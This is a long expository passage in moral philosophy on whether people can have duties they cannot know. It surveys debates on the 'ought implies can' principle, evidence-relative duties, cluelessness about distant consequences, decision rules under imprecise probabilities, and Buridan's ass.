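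In *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations* (1995), Sider accepts that it is not wrong to keep the money once the will is gone, but holds that burning the will was wrong. The heir could have known this, so Access does not excuse the burning. Before the fire, the heir could also have read the will, so at that point Access does not remove the duty to donate either. Sider advises against adopting a weaker principle that requires only that a duty be knowable at some time. If an heir innocently put off reading the will for a day and then lost it in an accident, the weaker principle would allow that this heir still has a duty to donate.

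Sorensen replies that the heir could go further and avoid learning that it is wrong to burn the will. To condemn this, Sider needs a duty not to avoid such knowledge, but the heir could avoid learning of that duty too. By the tenth stage, Sorensen argues, the duty is too obscure to explain why shirking seems so wrong. Sider answers that each stage is a new case with its own wrong act, and doubts that anyone could describe a case at the tenth stage. Bondar adds that people can know a duty without knowing that they know it, so the heir does not need to know infinitely many things. An ordinary heir knows that it is wrong to destroy a will unread. The main problem with Sider's position is that neither an heir who burned the will nor an heir who lost it has a duty to donate afterwards. A defender could reduce this problem by saying that the heir who burned the will owes the charity something as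 amends.

Sider also rejects Sorensen's claim that Access rules out borderline duties, such as the one in Williams's case of the ambiguous promise. In reply to the worry that some duties depend on facts nobody can know, Sider says that people inclined to accept Access will reject moral theories that allow such duties. This is consistent, but it means that Access needs independent support to persuade someone who holds the fact-relative view. Defenders of Access have looked for that support in what people are able to do, what moral theories are for, and when people deserve blame.

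### Opening a safe without the combination

A beginner at chess can physically make any legal move, and some series of moves would beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, but the beginner still cannot beat him. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, uses this example against the theory that people ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. Finding the act with the best consequences is at least as hard as finding the winning moves. If people cannot produce the best consequences, and "ought" implies "can", then they have no duty to produce them.

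The argument depends on what it means to be able to do something. Howard-Snyder suggests that a person can do a thing only if choosing to do it would make success very likely. Success need not be certain, since the tennis player Pete Sampras could ace most opponents without doing so on every serve. Someone might object that a beginner who beats Karpov at chess by a fluke must have been able to beat him. If so, Howard-Snyder is prepared to accept that the theory has "about a one in a billion chance of being true", because people are about that likely to keep guessing the best acts correctly.

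Erik Carlson replied with the example of a safe that has a ten-digit combination. Someone who doesn't know the combination can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, which would open the safe. So this person can open the safe in one sense, but not in another, because there are ten billion possible combinations and they would almost certainly fail if they tried.

Andrić (2016) agrees with Howard-Snyder about ability. Anyone who can type could in principle type every word of an article explaining how to cure AIDS, but it would be absurd to conclude that they can write the article and therefore ought to. Andrić still thinks Howard-Snyder's argument fails, because the theory's general formula explains what makes an act obligatory and does not add a separate duty to "produce the best consequences". If opening the safe would be best, the theory implies that one ought to dial a particular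 series of digits, which anyone with a working finger can do.

The same distinction applies to Max. He cannot take the better route at will, because if he tries, he has no better than an even chance of picking it. But he can use the door, which is what the fact-relative view requires. The argument from ability therefore does not rule out his unknowable duty, unless one must also be able to do one's duty for the reason that it is one's duty. In a comment on Howard-Snyder's paper, Qizilbash likewise thinks that the theory is best defended by applying it only to acts people can perform, but argues that other considerations about ability still discredit it. In a separate book chapter, Andrić also argues that the reasons for accepting "ought implies can" count against the theory, even if the principle itself does not.

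### What a moral theory is for

Väyrynen, in *Ethical Theories and Moral Guidance* (2006), distinguishes two aims a moral theory can have, explaining why acts are right or wrong and helping people act rightly. People may not easily recognise the features that make acts right, so a theory might explain rightness well but be little use as a guide. Väyrynen examines what he calls the Guidance Constraint, which would make this a defect: other things being roughly equal, a theory is better to the extent that it provides adequate moral guidance.

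A theory provides adequate guidance if it gives people a reliable way of doing the right thing for the right reasons, and if normal adults can use this method with the information and reasoning powers they have. The method can be indirect, as when a utilitarian who cannot calculate total happiness does well by keeping promises and telling the truth. A rule of thumb can be more reliable in practice than the exact standard.

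Väyrynen argues against basing the constraint on "ought implies can". Suppose the only way to disarm a bomb that would kill millions is to open a safe and press a green button inside. If "can" means only physical ability and opportunity, you can open the safe, so the principle allows that you ought to, even if you have no means of working out how. To explain why "open the safe" is poor guidance, "can" must also involve knowledge in some way. But it cannot require that you already know how to do the act, because some ignorance is culpable. For example, people who have never kept a pet still ought to know not to dry a puppy in a microwave.

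The remaining option is that you ought to do only what you can know how to do, but this could mean what you can know in principle, what a conscientious normal adult can know, or what you in particular can reasonably find out. People have different duties under each reading, so choosing among them is a moral decision, not a matter of what the word "ought" means. It is also coherent to say that someone had a duty they could not have known how to fulfil and is therefore excused. Bradley (2024) notes that philosophers have written a great deal about "ought implies can" and about how the meaning of "ought" shifts with context, but almost nothing about how the two interact.

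Väyrynen traces the demand for guidance to autonomy and fairness. People who accept a moral theory want to govern themselves by its ideals, which they cannot do if the theory leaves them to choose by tossing a coin. It also seems unfair if conscientious people can lead a morally successful life only by luck.

Unknowable duties may still be possible. The Guidance Constraint is comparative, so a theory can contain some unknowable duties and still be the best one available. Max's case also shows two ways to measure reliability. If he treats the door and the crowd as equal and picks at random, he will do what the fact-relative view requires only half the time, which is very poor guidance. But if reaching the goal is what matters, the guidance is very good, because he will never give up more than 0.001 of his chance of escape. Fairness is a weightier concern in Greensboro, where the same 50% chance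 of error could destroy a city.

#### Knowing enough to succeed

In *Abolishing Morality in Biomedical Ethics*, Crutchfield and Scheall defend a much stronger requirement. On their view, people have a duty to perform an act only if they know of it, know that it is relevant to their situation, and know how to perform it so that it achieves its purpose. They summarise this as "ought implies knows enough to". Not knowing how to help therefore removes a person's duty to help, but does not create a duty to refrain from helping.

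They argue that "can" always involves knowledge, because what people can do depends on what they know of and know how to do. They also report experiments in which participants who were told everything about a person's ignorance were less likely to say that the person had a moral obligation. They conclude that bioethicists should stop telling doctors, patients and families what they are morally obliged to do, since ethicists rarely know enough about what these people know.

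The claim about "can" is hard to accept, because people also use the word for bare physical ability, as Carlson's safe example shows. The experiments show when people attribute duties, but participants who thought an ignorant person blameless might have expressed this by denying that the person had a duty. The requirement also rules out far more than undetectable duties. Even in the original case, where the door offers a 0.80 chance of escape and the crowd 0.60, Max does not know enough to ensure his escape. If having a duty requires knowing how to achieve its purpose, he has no duty to use the door, even though it is plainly his best option. Crutchfield and Scheall allow that someone with partial knowledge can have a duty up to the extent of that knowledge, which might cover trying the door. But then the requirement is only that he know how to try, not that he know how to achieve the purpose.

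### Whether people always know what their evidence supports

Defenders of the evidence-relative view often claim as an advantage that people can always work out what it requires. On that view, Max has no duty to use a door that is better only by an undetectable 0.001. But people can be wrong about their evidence as well as about the world. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that any condition can hold without people being able to know that it does, apart from trivial exceptions such as two and two making five, which never holds. Srinivasan (2015) draws out the consequences for ethics in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*.

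Williamson's example is feeling cold. Someone who feels only just cold enough to count as cold may correctly believe that they do. Had they been slightly warmer, they would not have felt cold, but they would probably still have believed that they did, because people are not sensitive to such small differences. A true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not be wrong in very similar cases, so this person feels cold but cannot know it.

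The argument applies directly to evidence. Suppose Max listens at the back door while the sound of footsteps in the alley slowly grows. At first his evidence supports a 0.80 chance of escape by the door and a 0.60 chance through the crowd. The chance for the door falls by 0.001 each second, and Max cannot tell his evidence in one second from his evidence in the next. At second 199 the door is still the better route, by 0.601 to 0.600, and at second 200 the two routes tie.

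1. If Max knows at some second that his evidence favours the door, it must still favour the door one second later. Otherwise he would have been wrong in a case he could not tell from his own.
2. Suppose that whenever his evidence favours the door, he can know that it does, and that he pays close enough attention to know whatever he can.
3. His evidence favours the door at the start, so he knows this, so it favours the door one second later, and so on without end.
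4. But after 200 seconds it no longer favours the door, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

At second 199, the evidence-relative view implies that Max ought to use the door, but he cannot know that he ought to. The view therefore also implies that some acts are better even though the agent cannot detect that they are.

Requiring knowledge does not solve the problem. Suppose Max ought to use the door only if he can know that his evidence favours it. By the same reasoning, he can know this until second 198 at the latest, but can know that he knows it only until second 197. At second 198 he could have a duty without being able to know that he has it. Each further level of knowledge becomes impossible at least one second earlier, so if a duty required 200 levels, he would have no duty to use the door even at the start, when it is clearly better.

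Some critics reject the argument's assumption about knowledge. Others say that feeling cold may consist partly in being disposed to judge that one feels cold, so that the feeling and the judgement cannot occur separately. That reply is more plausible for sensations than for evidence, since what evidence supports does not usually depend on what anyone thinks it supports. Srinivasan also appeals to the ordinary experience of being unsure, after careful thought, whether one is angry or merely annoyed. Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and argues from psychological research that people often know their own minds less well than they know the world around them.

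#### Guidance without certainty

Srinivasan argues that if a moral rule can guide people only when they can always tell which acts comply with it, no rule can guide anyone. If guidance requires less than that, many fact-relative rules provide it too. For example, a host can obviously follow the rule that one should set a Passover table with one more place than there will be guests, even though the host cannot always know how many guests will come. A rule can even give guidance when nobody can tell for certain how to comply. If ticket-holders in a lottery ought to buy a Ferrari today only if they will win tomorrow, they can tell that they will probably comply by not buying one.

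One can reply that guidance comes in degrees and that evidence-relative rules provide more of it. Srinivasan accepts that this may be so, but says that the question is largely empirical and that fact-relative rules might turn out to guide people better. Max's case supports the reply to some extent. He can fail to know what his evidence supports when the routes are nearly equal, but mistakes then matter little. If he leaves by the door 20 seconds too late, his evidence favours the crowd by only 0.02. In Greensboro, by contrast, not knowing which button is which puts a whole city at risk. Williamson's argument refutes the claim that evidence-relative duties are always knowable, but they may still be knowable in most cases where a mistake would be serious.

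### Expected values that nobody can calculate

People can also misjudge their evidence when the options are far apart, because there is too much to work out. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, directs this objection at utilitarians who adopt expected value because nobody can tell which act will be best. Finding the best act requires knowing what each option would lead to and how good that would be. If that is daunting, Feldman says, it is "double-daunting" to find the act with the highest expected value, which requires knowing the value and probability of everything that each option might lead to.

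Feldman's example is a doctor choosing between a safe drug and two gambles. A real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, or any of about 288 million pairs of them, even before considering doses. Each prescription might have thousands of outcomes, and the doctor has no particular probability or value in mind for most of them. The doctor could not evaluate them all before the patient died.

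Utilitarians such as J. J. C. Smart reply that rough estimates are good enough. Feldman answers that if people may guess at expected values, they may as well guess which act will actually be best. But the two kinds of guess can lead to different acts. A doctor who guesses which drug is best will gamble on a risky one, while a doctor who roughly estimates expected values will choose the safe drug, even if the estimates are very inaccurate.

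Rough estimates don't help when the difference between the options is small. Suppose Max has a record of several million escape attempts by each route but no time to add up the results, which put the chance of escape 0.001 higher by the door. If the whole record counts as his evidence, he ought to use the door but cannot know this in time. If only what he can work out in time counts, he has no such duty, but then what people ought to do depends on how quickly they can do arithmetic.

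### Duties that people break without blame

Supporters of unknowable duties say that an ignorant person can do wrong without deserving blame. Sider distinguishes Access from the principle that an act is blameworthy only if the agent could have known that it would be blameworthy. Sider accepts something like this principle but is agnostic about Access. On this view, someone who pushes the wrong button in Greensboro has an excuse, but that does not settle whether pushing it was wrong. Carrier's notion of warranted but false moral belief has a similar role in Goal Theory.

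The early twentieth-century moral philosopher W. D. Ross thought that requirement and blame were hard to separate, because the notion of an obligation suggests that failing to meet it is blameworthy. Srinivasan argues that no moral rule can guarantee that everyone who breaks it is blameworthy. Suppose Fred ought to give his money to the more effective of two charities. He knows this and researches them thoroughly, but misleading evidence leads him to choose the less effective one. He breaks the rule through bad luck and doesn't deserve blame. If people cannot always tell which acts comply with a rule, even someone who knows the rule and tries hard to follow it can break it in this way. This is also true of evidence-relative rules, so their supporters cannot claim that only their view makes all wrongdoing blameworthy.

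Feldman's examples show that an act's expected value does not settle whether the person who does it deserves blame. A doctor who has been drinking gives up on the calculations and hands over the first pills in the drawer. They happen to have the highest expected value, but he still deserves blame. Another doctor checks every figure twice, but a burst of solar radiation makes her calculator give the wrong answer. She deserves no blame for prescribing a drug with a lower expected value as a result. Blame depends largely on how carefully and conscientiously people act, and neither the facts about the drugs nor the evidence about them determines that.

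Excusing ignorant people removes much of the appeal of Access, since "I had no way of knowing" can be a complete defence against blame even if the act was wrong. Such an excuse is less help to someone who still has to choose, like Jill with her three drugs. But when nobody can detect that one option is better, no available advice could improve the choice. The two sides then agree about what a sensible person would do and whether to blame them, and disagree only about whether the act was wrong.

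That disagreement still affects how people judge their past. Väyrynen thinks that a life full of excused wrongdoing would be a poor moral achievement, so it matters whether conscientious people can avoid wrongdoing. Srinivasan accepts that they sometimes can't, and compares them to Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. Suppose a huge trial later reveals that the health minister unknowingly chose the slightly weaker treatment. The minister should now switch treatments on either view. The fact-relative view implies that the minister had been acting wrongly all along, while the evidence-relative view implies that either treatment was permissible until the results came in. On both views, the minister can regret the extra deaths but doesn't deserve blame for them.

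## Effects too distant to foresee

A difference of 0.001 between two routes is hard to discover because it is small. Even when two acts differ enormously, it can be impossible to discover which is better, because most of their effects lie in the distant future.

Whether distant effects matter depends on the goal. Suppose Max wants only to evade arrest tonight. By morning he is either free or in custody, and nothing that happens later can change how well the back door served that goal. If he instead wants the best outcome overall, every later effect counts. Hurrying through the alley, he might delay a stranger by a few seconds, which might change which child the stranger conceives that night. Whether Max ought to have used the door would then depend partly on everything that child and the child's descendants ever do.

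Consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, rank acts by a goal of the second kind. But as Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016), any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so others face the difficulty too. Under Goal Theory, it arises for anyone who, if rational and informed, would care how distant strangers' lives go.

### How small acts change who is born

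James Lenman turned the difficulty into an argument against consequentialism in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Shiller quotes its central story in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard kills everyone in a village except Angie, a pregnant woman he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler would never have existed if Richard had killed her.

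The story is less unusual than it looks. A person's lines of descent double with each generation back, so about 2¹⁰⁰ of them connect Hitler to Angie's generation. As Shiller explains, that is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so most people of that time who had any twentieth-century descendants were ancestors of Hitler.

Much smaller acts also change who is born. In Greaves's example, you stop to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both your journeys, so you slightly delay or advance other people, who do the same to others. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds will very probably change which sperm fertilises the egg. The different child does different things over a lifetime, which changes who else is born.

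MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* reconstructs the argument in more steps than these:

1. Acts that change who is born, directly or indirectly, have massive effects that nobody can foresee. They include many of the acts that matter most morally and a great many trivial ones.
2. The foreseeable effects of such acts are a tiny part of their total effects.
3. So if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly.
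4. Starting the Holocaust changed who was later born on a vast scale, so on this theory people can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it.
5. People can tell that he did, so the theory is false.

Someone who believes in unknowable duties could accept the third step and excuse people for their ignorance. The fourth step is much harder to accept, because it concerns one of the clearest cases of wrongdoing.

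One objection to the argument is that effects do not last. Moore suggested in 1903 that an act's effects become trifling after a while, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that changes in who exists do not fade like ripples. The difference between what one child does and what another would have done usually matters more than one safe crossing, and the number of such changes grows with each generation.

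Shiller defends Moore's conclusion on other grounds. If the laws of nature leave some events to chance, an act leaves a huge number of futures open. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change which card you are likely to draw after a fair shuffle. Similarly, sparing Angie might change the chance that Hitler himself is born, but hardly change the chance that someone like him is. This argument works only if nature contains real chance, which is unclear, and if the futures an act leaves open resemble a random sample of all those that were possible before.

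In *Clues for consequentialists* (2014), Joanna Burch-Brown appeals instead to statistics, arguing that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that people have good reason to follow strategies based on them. But the records that reveal these patterns cover only effects near enough for someone to have observed.

### Whether unknown effects cancel

Greaves shows that distant effects can add up to a large total even if each is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose an act has a million later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. Many will cancel, but on average the total will be about 800 units away from zero. A known benefit of one unit then determines which act is better only if the other effects add up to exactly zero, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. The act with the known benefit therefore has about a 0.5004 chance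 of being the better one.

Unknown effects can still cancel in an expected value. Suppose helping the old lady has a known benefit of 1 and will also lead, by some route nobody can trace, to an effect worth either +1,000 or −1,000. If the two are equally likely, the expected gain from helping is

1 + 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 1.

Given your evidence, you ought to help because of the local benefit, even though there is an even chance that walking on would have been better. This answer also weakens Feldman's complaint that expected values are even harder to find than actual ones. Greaves notes that to compare two acts we need only the difference between their expected values, and effects that are equally likely whichever act we choose do not affect that difference.

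However, the ranking has to use expected value. If your end is that the better of the two futures comes about, each act has a 0.5 chance of achieving it. Finlay's formula then ranks helping and walking on equally, and the old lady's crossing makes no difference.

The chances also have to be almost exactly equal. If p is the chance of the good effect, the expected gain from helping is

1 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 999,

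which is negative if p is below 0.4995. The usual justification for setting p at exactly 0.5 is the principle of indifference. It requires people to give two rival possibilities the same probability when they have no more reason to believe one than the other.

Lenman rejects this principle, as many philosophers of probability do. The standard objection is that its results depend on how we list the possibilities. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that each cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a chance of one half if we list the possibilities as "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we list red and nine other colours. Finlay's formula had a similar problem when we split the crowd into two places to stand.

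Greaves answers that the objection refutes only an unrestricted principle. Anyone who knows only that a coin has two sides should give heads a probability of one half. Medical researchers also need a neutral starting point before they can draw conclusions from a trial. Without some such principle, nobody could criticise a person who arbitrarily sets p at 0.1, calculates an expected loss of 799 from helping, and therefore doesn't help. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves concludes that the two stories deserve equal probability, but admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restricted principle in general.

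In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Mason holds that the principle has no independent defence but that practical reasoning cannot do without it. This raises the same problem for Lenman's own view as for consequentialism, although needing the principle does not make it true.

As MIT OpenCourseWare explains, Lenman also argues that a consequentialist could justify relying on expected consequences only by showing that doing so produces the best actual results, which nobody can show. This objection works against someone who takes the fact-relative ought as basic and treats expected value as a mere method. If the basic ought depends instead on people's evidence, expected value needs no such justification.

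### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple", because our ignorance is the same for both acts. In "complex" cases, there are reasons to think one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better than the other's, and reasons to think the opposite. These reasons differ in kind, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

Her main example is donating money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the young lives that the nets save, but saving children also affects the size of the population. More children survive to have children of their own, while parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, reports that many studies find that lower birth rates offset the lives saved, while others find that they do so only in part. It is also unclear whether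 a larger population would be good. It would put more strain on the natural world, but larger populations also seem to produce more inventions, and some philosophers think that extra happy lives are good in themselves.

Greaves denies that the principle of indifference applies to these arguments, because they are not symmetrical. No sensible rule requires people to give a claim a probability of 0.5 whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

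*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, making cluelessness a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Even everyday acts are hard to classify as simple. Helping someone across a busy road makes that person slightly more likely to live longer, and longer lives also have systematic effects. Greaves herself finds the complex structure in decisions about which degree to take, whether to have children and even whether to give up caffeine. Most people make such decisions without much distress, so she wonders whether the distress some donors feel is excessive or has another source.

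Suppose that giving bednets has a known benefit of 1 and a distant effect worth either +1,000 or −1,000. Suppose also that the evidence only narrows the chance of the good effect to between 0.4 and 0.6. By the formula above, the expected gain ranges from −199 to +201. Increasing the known benefit to 2 changes the range only to −198 to +202. The known benefit would have to exceed 200 to guarantee a positive expected gain.

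Taking the middle of the range would return us to a single number. *A note against the maximality rule* points out that putting probabilities on the probabilities within the range also produces a precise probability. If the evidence does not support one precise figure for the chance of a good effect, it is unlikely to support precise figures for how likely each possible chance is.

### Rules for a range of probabilities

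Call a probability admissible if the evidence does not rule it out. Mogensen compares several rules for choosing when there are many admissible probabilities:

- The liberal rule permits an act if it has the highest expected value on at least one admissible probability.
- The maximality rule permits an act unless some other act has a higher expected value on every admissible probability.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest expected value each act has on any admissible probability, and requires the act for which that figure is highest.

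Greaves calls the second rule "liberal". The first two rules resemble Levi's test and Sen's maximal options, with a range of probabilities in place of a range of weights. These two rules agree when there are only two options. If the alternative to giving bednets has an expected value of zero, both rules permit either choice, because giving bednets has a positive expected value at a probability of 0.6 and a negative one at 0.4.

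The rules can lead to different choices when there is a third option. Suppose a donor can pay for bednets, for family planning, or for a sick child's day out. Let p be the chance that a larger population would be good. Since bednets increase the population and family planning reduces it, the expected value is 2,000p − 999 for bednets and 1,000 − 2,000p for family planning. For simplicity, suppose the day out is worth 0.1 and has no distant effects.

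| Donation | Expected value if p = 0.4 | Expected value if p = 0.6 | Liberal rule | Maximality rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | −199 | 201 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Family planning | 200 | −200 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Day out | 0.1 | 0.1 | Forbidden | Permitted | Required |

The day out is like Max's escape over the roof. For each value of p, at least one of the other two options is worth 0.5 or more, but neither is better than the day out at every value of p.

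Mogensen accepts that it is a drawback for a rule to permit an act that is best on no admissible probability, but finds faults in the other rules too. The liberal rule permits the day out if the only alternative is bednets, or if the only alternative is family planning, yet forbids it when both are available. The worst-case rule obliges people to act as if the worst estimate for each act were correct. Its verdict also depends on which act has the uncertain effects. If bednets are worth exactly 1 and withholding them has the uncertain distant effect, worth 1,000 − 2,000p, the difference between the two acts still runs from −199 to +201. But the rule now requires giving the nets, whereas it forbade giving them when their own effects were uncertain.

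An example from Adam Elga shows another weakness of the permissive rules. Someone offers you two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if a certain claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. If the chance that the claim is true may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet has an expected value between −$5 and $10. The maximality rule therefore permits you to refuse each bet as it is offered, and so to miss the guaranteed $5. The worst-case rule does better here if you plan ahead, because you can see that accepting the first bet will lead you to accept the second.

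### What maximality permits

Mogensen applies the maximality rule to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a critically ill child's wish. GiveWell, which rates charities, estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500 by distributing bednets. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with the time and money they give, think the second charity is clearly better.

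If the goal is instead the best outcome overall, most of the difference in expected value comes from possible effects on the distant future, such as a tiny change in the risk of human extinction. Mogensen thinks that even a change of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point could dominate the calculation. The evidence does not show whether bednets raise or lower that risk. If at least one admissible probability favours Make-A-Wish, the maximality rule permits an impartial donor to choose it. The same reasoning would apply to most comparisons between charities. Mogensen also doubts that donors would be required to support projects aimed directly at the distant future, because there is little evidence that those projects work.

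Mogensen does not claim to have proved that the probabilities must be spread so widely, or that the maximality rule is correct. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but knows of no decision theory that supports them and also gives due weight to both the distant future and how uncertain we are.

Almost everything is permissible on this view, as it is when many acts tie for best. But unlike someone facing a known tie, the donor knows the choice may matter enormously, and a small advantage on one side does not settle it. Greaves therefore doubts that a rule permitting both acts can explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable. She prefers to say that it is indeterminate which act is permissible. A stricter rule would forbid any act that another act beats on some admissible probability. Both acts would then be forbidden, and the donor would still have to choose.

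The maximality rule has attracted new criticism. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report on an essay competition about cluelessness with Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni as judges. The winner, Elliott Thornley, points out that acts that are best on no admissible probability lose to a suitable random choice among the others. In the example above, a donor who tosses a coin between bednets and family planning has an expected value of

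0.5 × (2,000p − 999) + 0.5 × (1,000 − 2,000p) = 0.5,

whatever p may be. That beats the day out's 0.1 on every admissible probability, so even the maximality rule forbids the day out once tossing a coin is an option. Clifton admires the argument but replies that being best on one admissible probability is very thin support, since the same act may look terrible on another.

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) objects that what the rule requires can depend on exactly where we draw the edge of the range. If p lies between 0.4996 and 0.6, the expected gain from giving bednets instead of nothing runs from 0.2 to 201, and one ought to give them. If the range starts at 0.4994, the gain runs from −0.2 to 201, and one may keep the money. Vinding suggests measuring how strongly the evidence favours an act, for instance by dividing the difference between the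 midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Comparing the original range of −199 to 201 with the certain zero from giving nothing yields 1 ÷ 200, or 0.005, in favour of the nets. Clifton worries that if the edges of the range are hopelessly vague, nobody can calculate this figure either.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The examples so far assume that people can at least list the possible effects. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that they cannot, because nobody has conceived of many of the futures that matter. The usual way to represent this is to add a "catch-all" possibility that stands for everything missing from the list.

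Even a small probability assigned to a catch-all for unforeseen outcomes can leave it unclear whether an act's expected gain is positive or negative. Suppose an act has a 0.99 chance of leading to one of the outcomes people have considered, with an average gain of 1, and a 0.01 chance of leading to something nobody has thought of. If the average gain in the second case could be anything from −1,000 to +1,000, the overall expected gain could be anything from −9.01 to +10.99. DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness*, a summary for general readers, concludes that "We aren't justified in c-preferring any action over any other", where to c-prefer an act is to prefer it because of its overall consequences.

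One could try to extend the cancelling argument by treating unimagined good and bad effects as equally likely. In a discussion of that summary, DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the net direction of these effects does not make them symmetrical, because learning of one new effect should change what we think about the others. But the evidence can be balanced now even if the next discovery would tip it. For example, a coin of unknown bias has an even chance of landing heads on its first toss, although the result will change the odds for the second. DiGiovanni's answer is stronger if people have already discovered enough unexpected effects to upset the balance.

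### Setting aside what one cannot assess

Many people would ignore distant effects they cannot assess and give to the charity that saves lives. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, try to turn this habit into a theory. They assign the following values to the two donations:

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they do not |
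|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor pays for bednets. The wish then has an expected value of 6, and the bednets between −60 and 15, so neither is better throughout the range. But the comparison is unclear only for people in the future. If the donor sets them aside, or "brackets" them, the bednets are better, with an expected value of 10 compared with 1 for the wish.

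The simplest version of the theory, bottom-up bracketing, sets aside each person for whom it is unclear which option is better. It can therefore recommend an option that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose plan A gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Ben or Cara, depending on an event whose probability nobody can estimate. Plan B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing under A. Whatever happens, plan B gives 20 in total and plan A gives 11. Yet it is unclear which plan is better for Ben or for Cara, so bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside and recommends A because A is better for Ann.

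Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here the largest such group is all three people, so the method favors plan B. In the charity example, it is the two children, so the method still favors the nets.

Both versions can rank options in a circle, because different comparisons may set aside different people. Someone who followed such a ranking one step at a time might end up with a slightly worse version of the option they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first excluding any plan that ordinary consequentialist comparisons would give the person reason to abandon, then bracketing only among the remaining plans.

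Hedden objects to the idea behind bottom-up bracketing. He argues that when it is unclear which plan is better for Ben, the reasons that concern Ben do not balance exactly, so a reason that concerns Ann need not settle the choice: "there was no tie to be broken." Kollin and colleagues call this question-begging, since on their view an unclear comparison gives no reason either way. If the question is which plan is better, the small-improvement test favours Hedden, because an extra $100 did not settle Max's choice between freedom and money. Kollin and colleagues can answer that bracketing is a theory of what to choose and need not say which option is better. But then their main evidence for bracketing is that it gives intuitive verdicts in cases like the charities.

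If they are right, people who want the best outcome overall should usually focus on near-term effects. But Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that no plausible degree of imprecision undermines the case for trying to improve the distant future. Kollin and colleagues reply that such efforts can easily backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals, for example, might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

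Lenman's original observation makes bracketing harder to apply. If nearly every act changes who will exist, there may be no fixed set of future people for whom to compare the acts. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing regions of space and time instead of people. An essay that shared second prize in the 2026 competition defends bottom-up bracketing by arguing that reasons to help come from individual people. DiGiovanni says the essay made him more favourable to this version, but he still doubts that it will guide donors. Bednets seem good for some people in the distant future and bad for others, and bracketing cannot remove people for whom the comparison is clear. The donor must then weigh one group's gains against the other's losses without knowing which are greater.

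## How to select when nothing favours one option

A donor who cannot tell which of two charities does more good still has to give to one of them or keep the money, and Max still has to leave by some route or stay where he is. The classic example of failing to select is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey midway between two equal piles of hay. Nothing favours either pile, so it eats from neither and starves.

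The philosopher Nicholas Rescher traced the history of the puzzle known as Buridan's ass in *Choice without Preference* (1960). The puzzle is much older than Jean Buridan, the fourteenth-century French philosopher it is named after. Aristotle mentions a man who is as hungry as he is thirsty and stands midway between food and drink, to mock a theory that the earth stays still because it has no more reason to move one way than another. Around 1095 the Persian theologian al-Ghazali imagined a man who may take only one of two equally tempting dates. Al-Ghazali thought the man would obviously take one, and concluded that the will can distinguish between two similar things. Buridan held that when two courses seem equally good, the will can only wait for circumstances to change. His critics probably added the donkey to ridicule him.

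Later philosophers often denied that the problem was real. As Champagne recounts in *Don't Be an Ass* (2015), Descartes thought that indifference between two options showed a lack of knowledge. Spinoza doubted whether someone unable to choose between them would still count as a person. Leibniz argued that perceptions too small to notice always incline us toward one option.

### Why a reason to take one is enough

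The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. An argument that you cannot rationally choose any of them goes as follows:

1. To choose a sweet is to take it for a reason.
2. A reason to take this sweet must be a reason to prefer it to the others.
3. The sweets are identical, so there is no such reason.
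4. Therefore you cannot rationally choose any of them.

Leibniz accepted this conclusion, writing that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice". But the second step is false if it is about acting for a reason in general. The sweet would taste good, which is a reason to take it instead of going without. That is an equally good reason to take the sweet next to it, so it does not explain why you took this one, but you can act sensibly without such an explanation.

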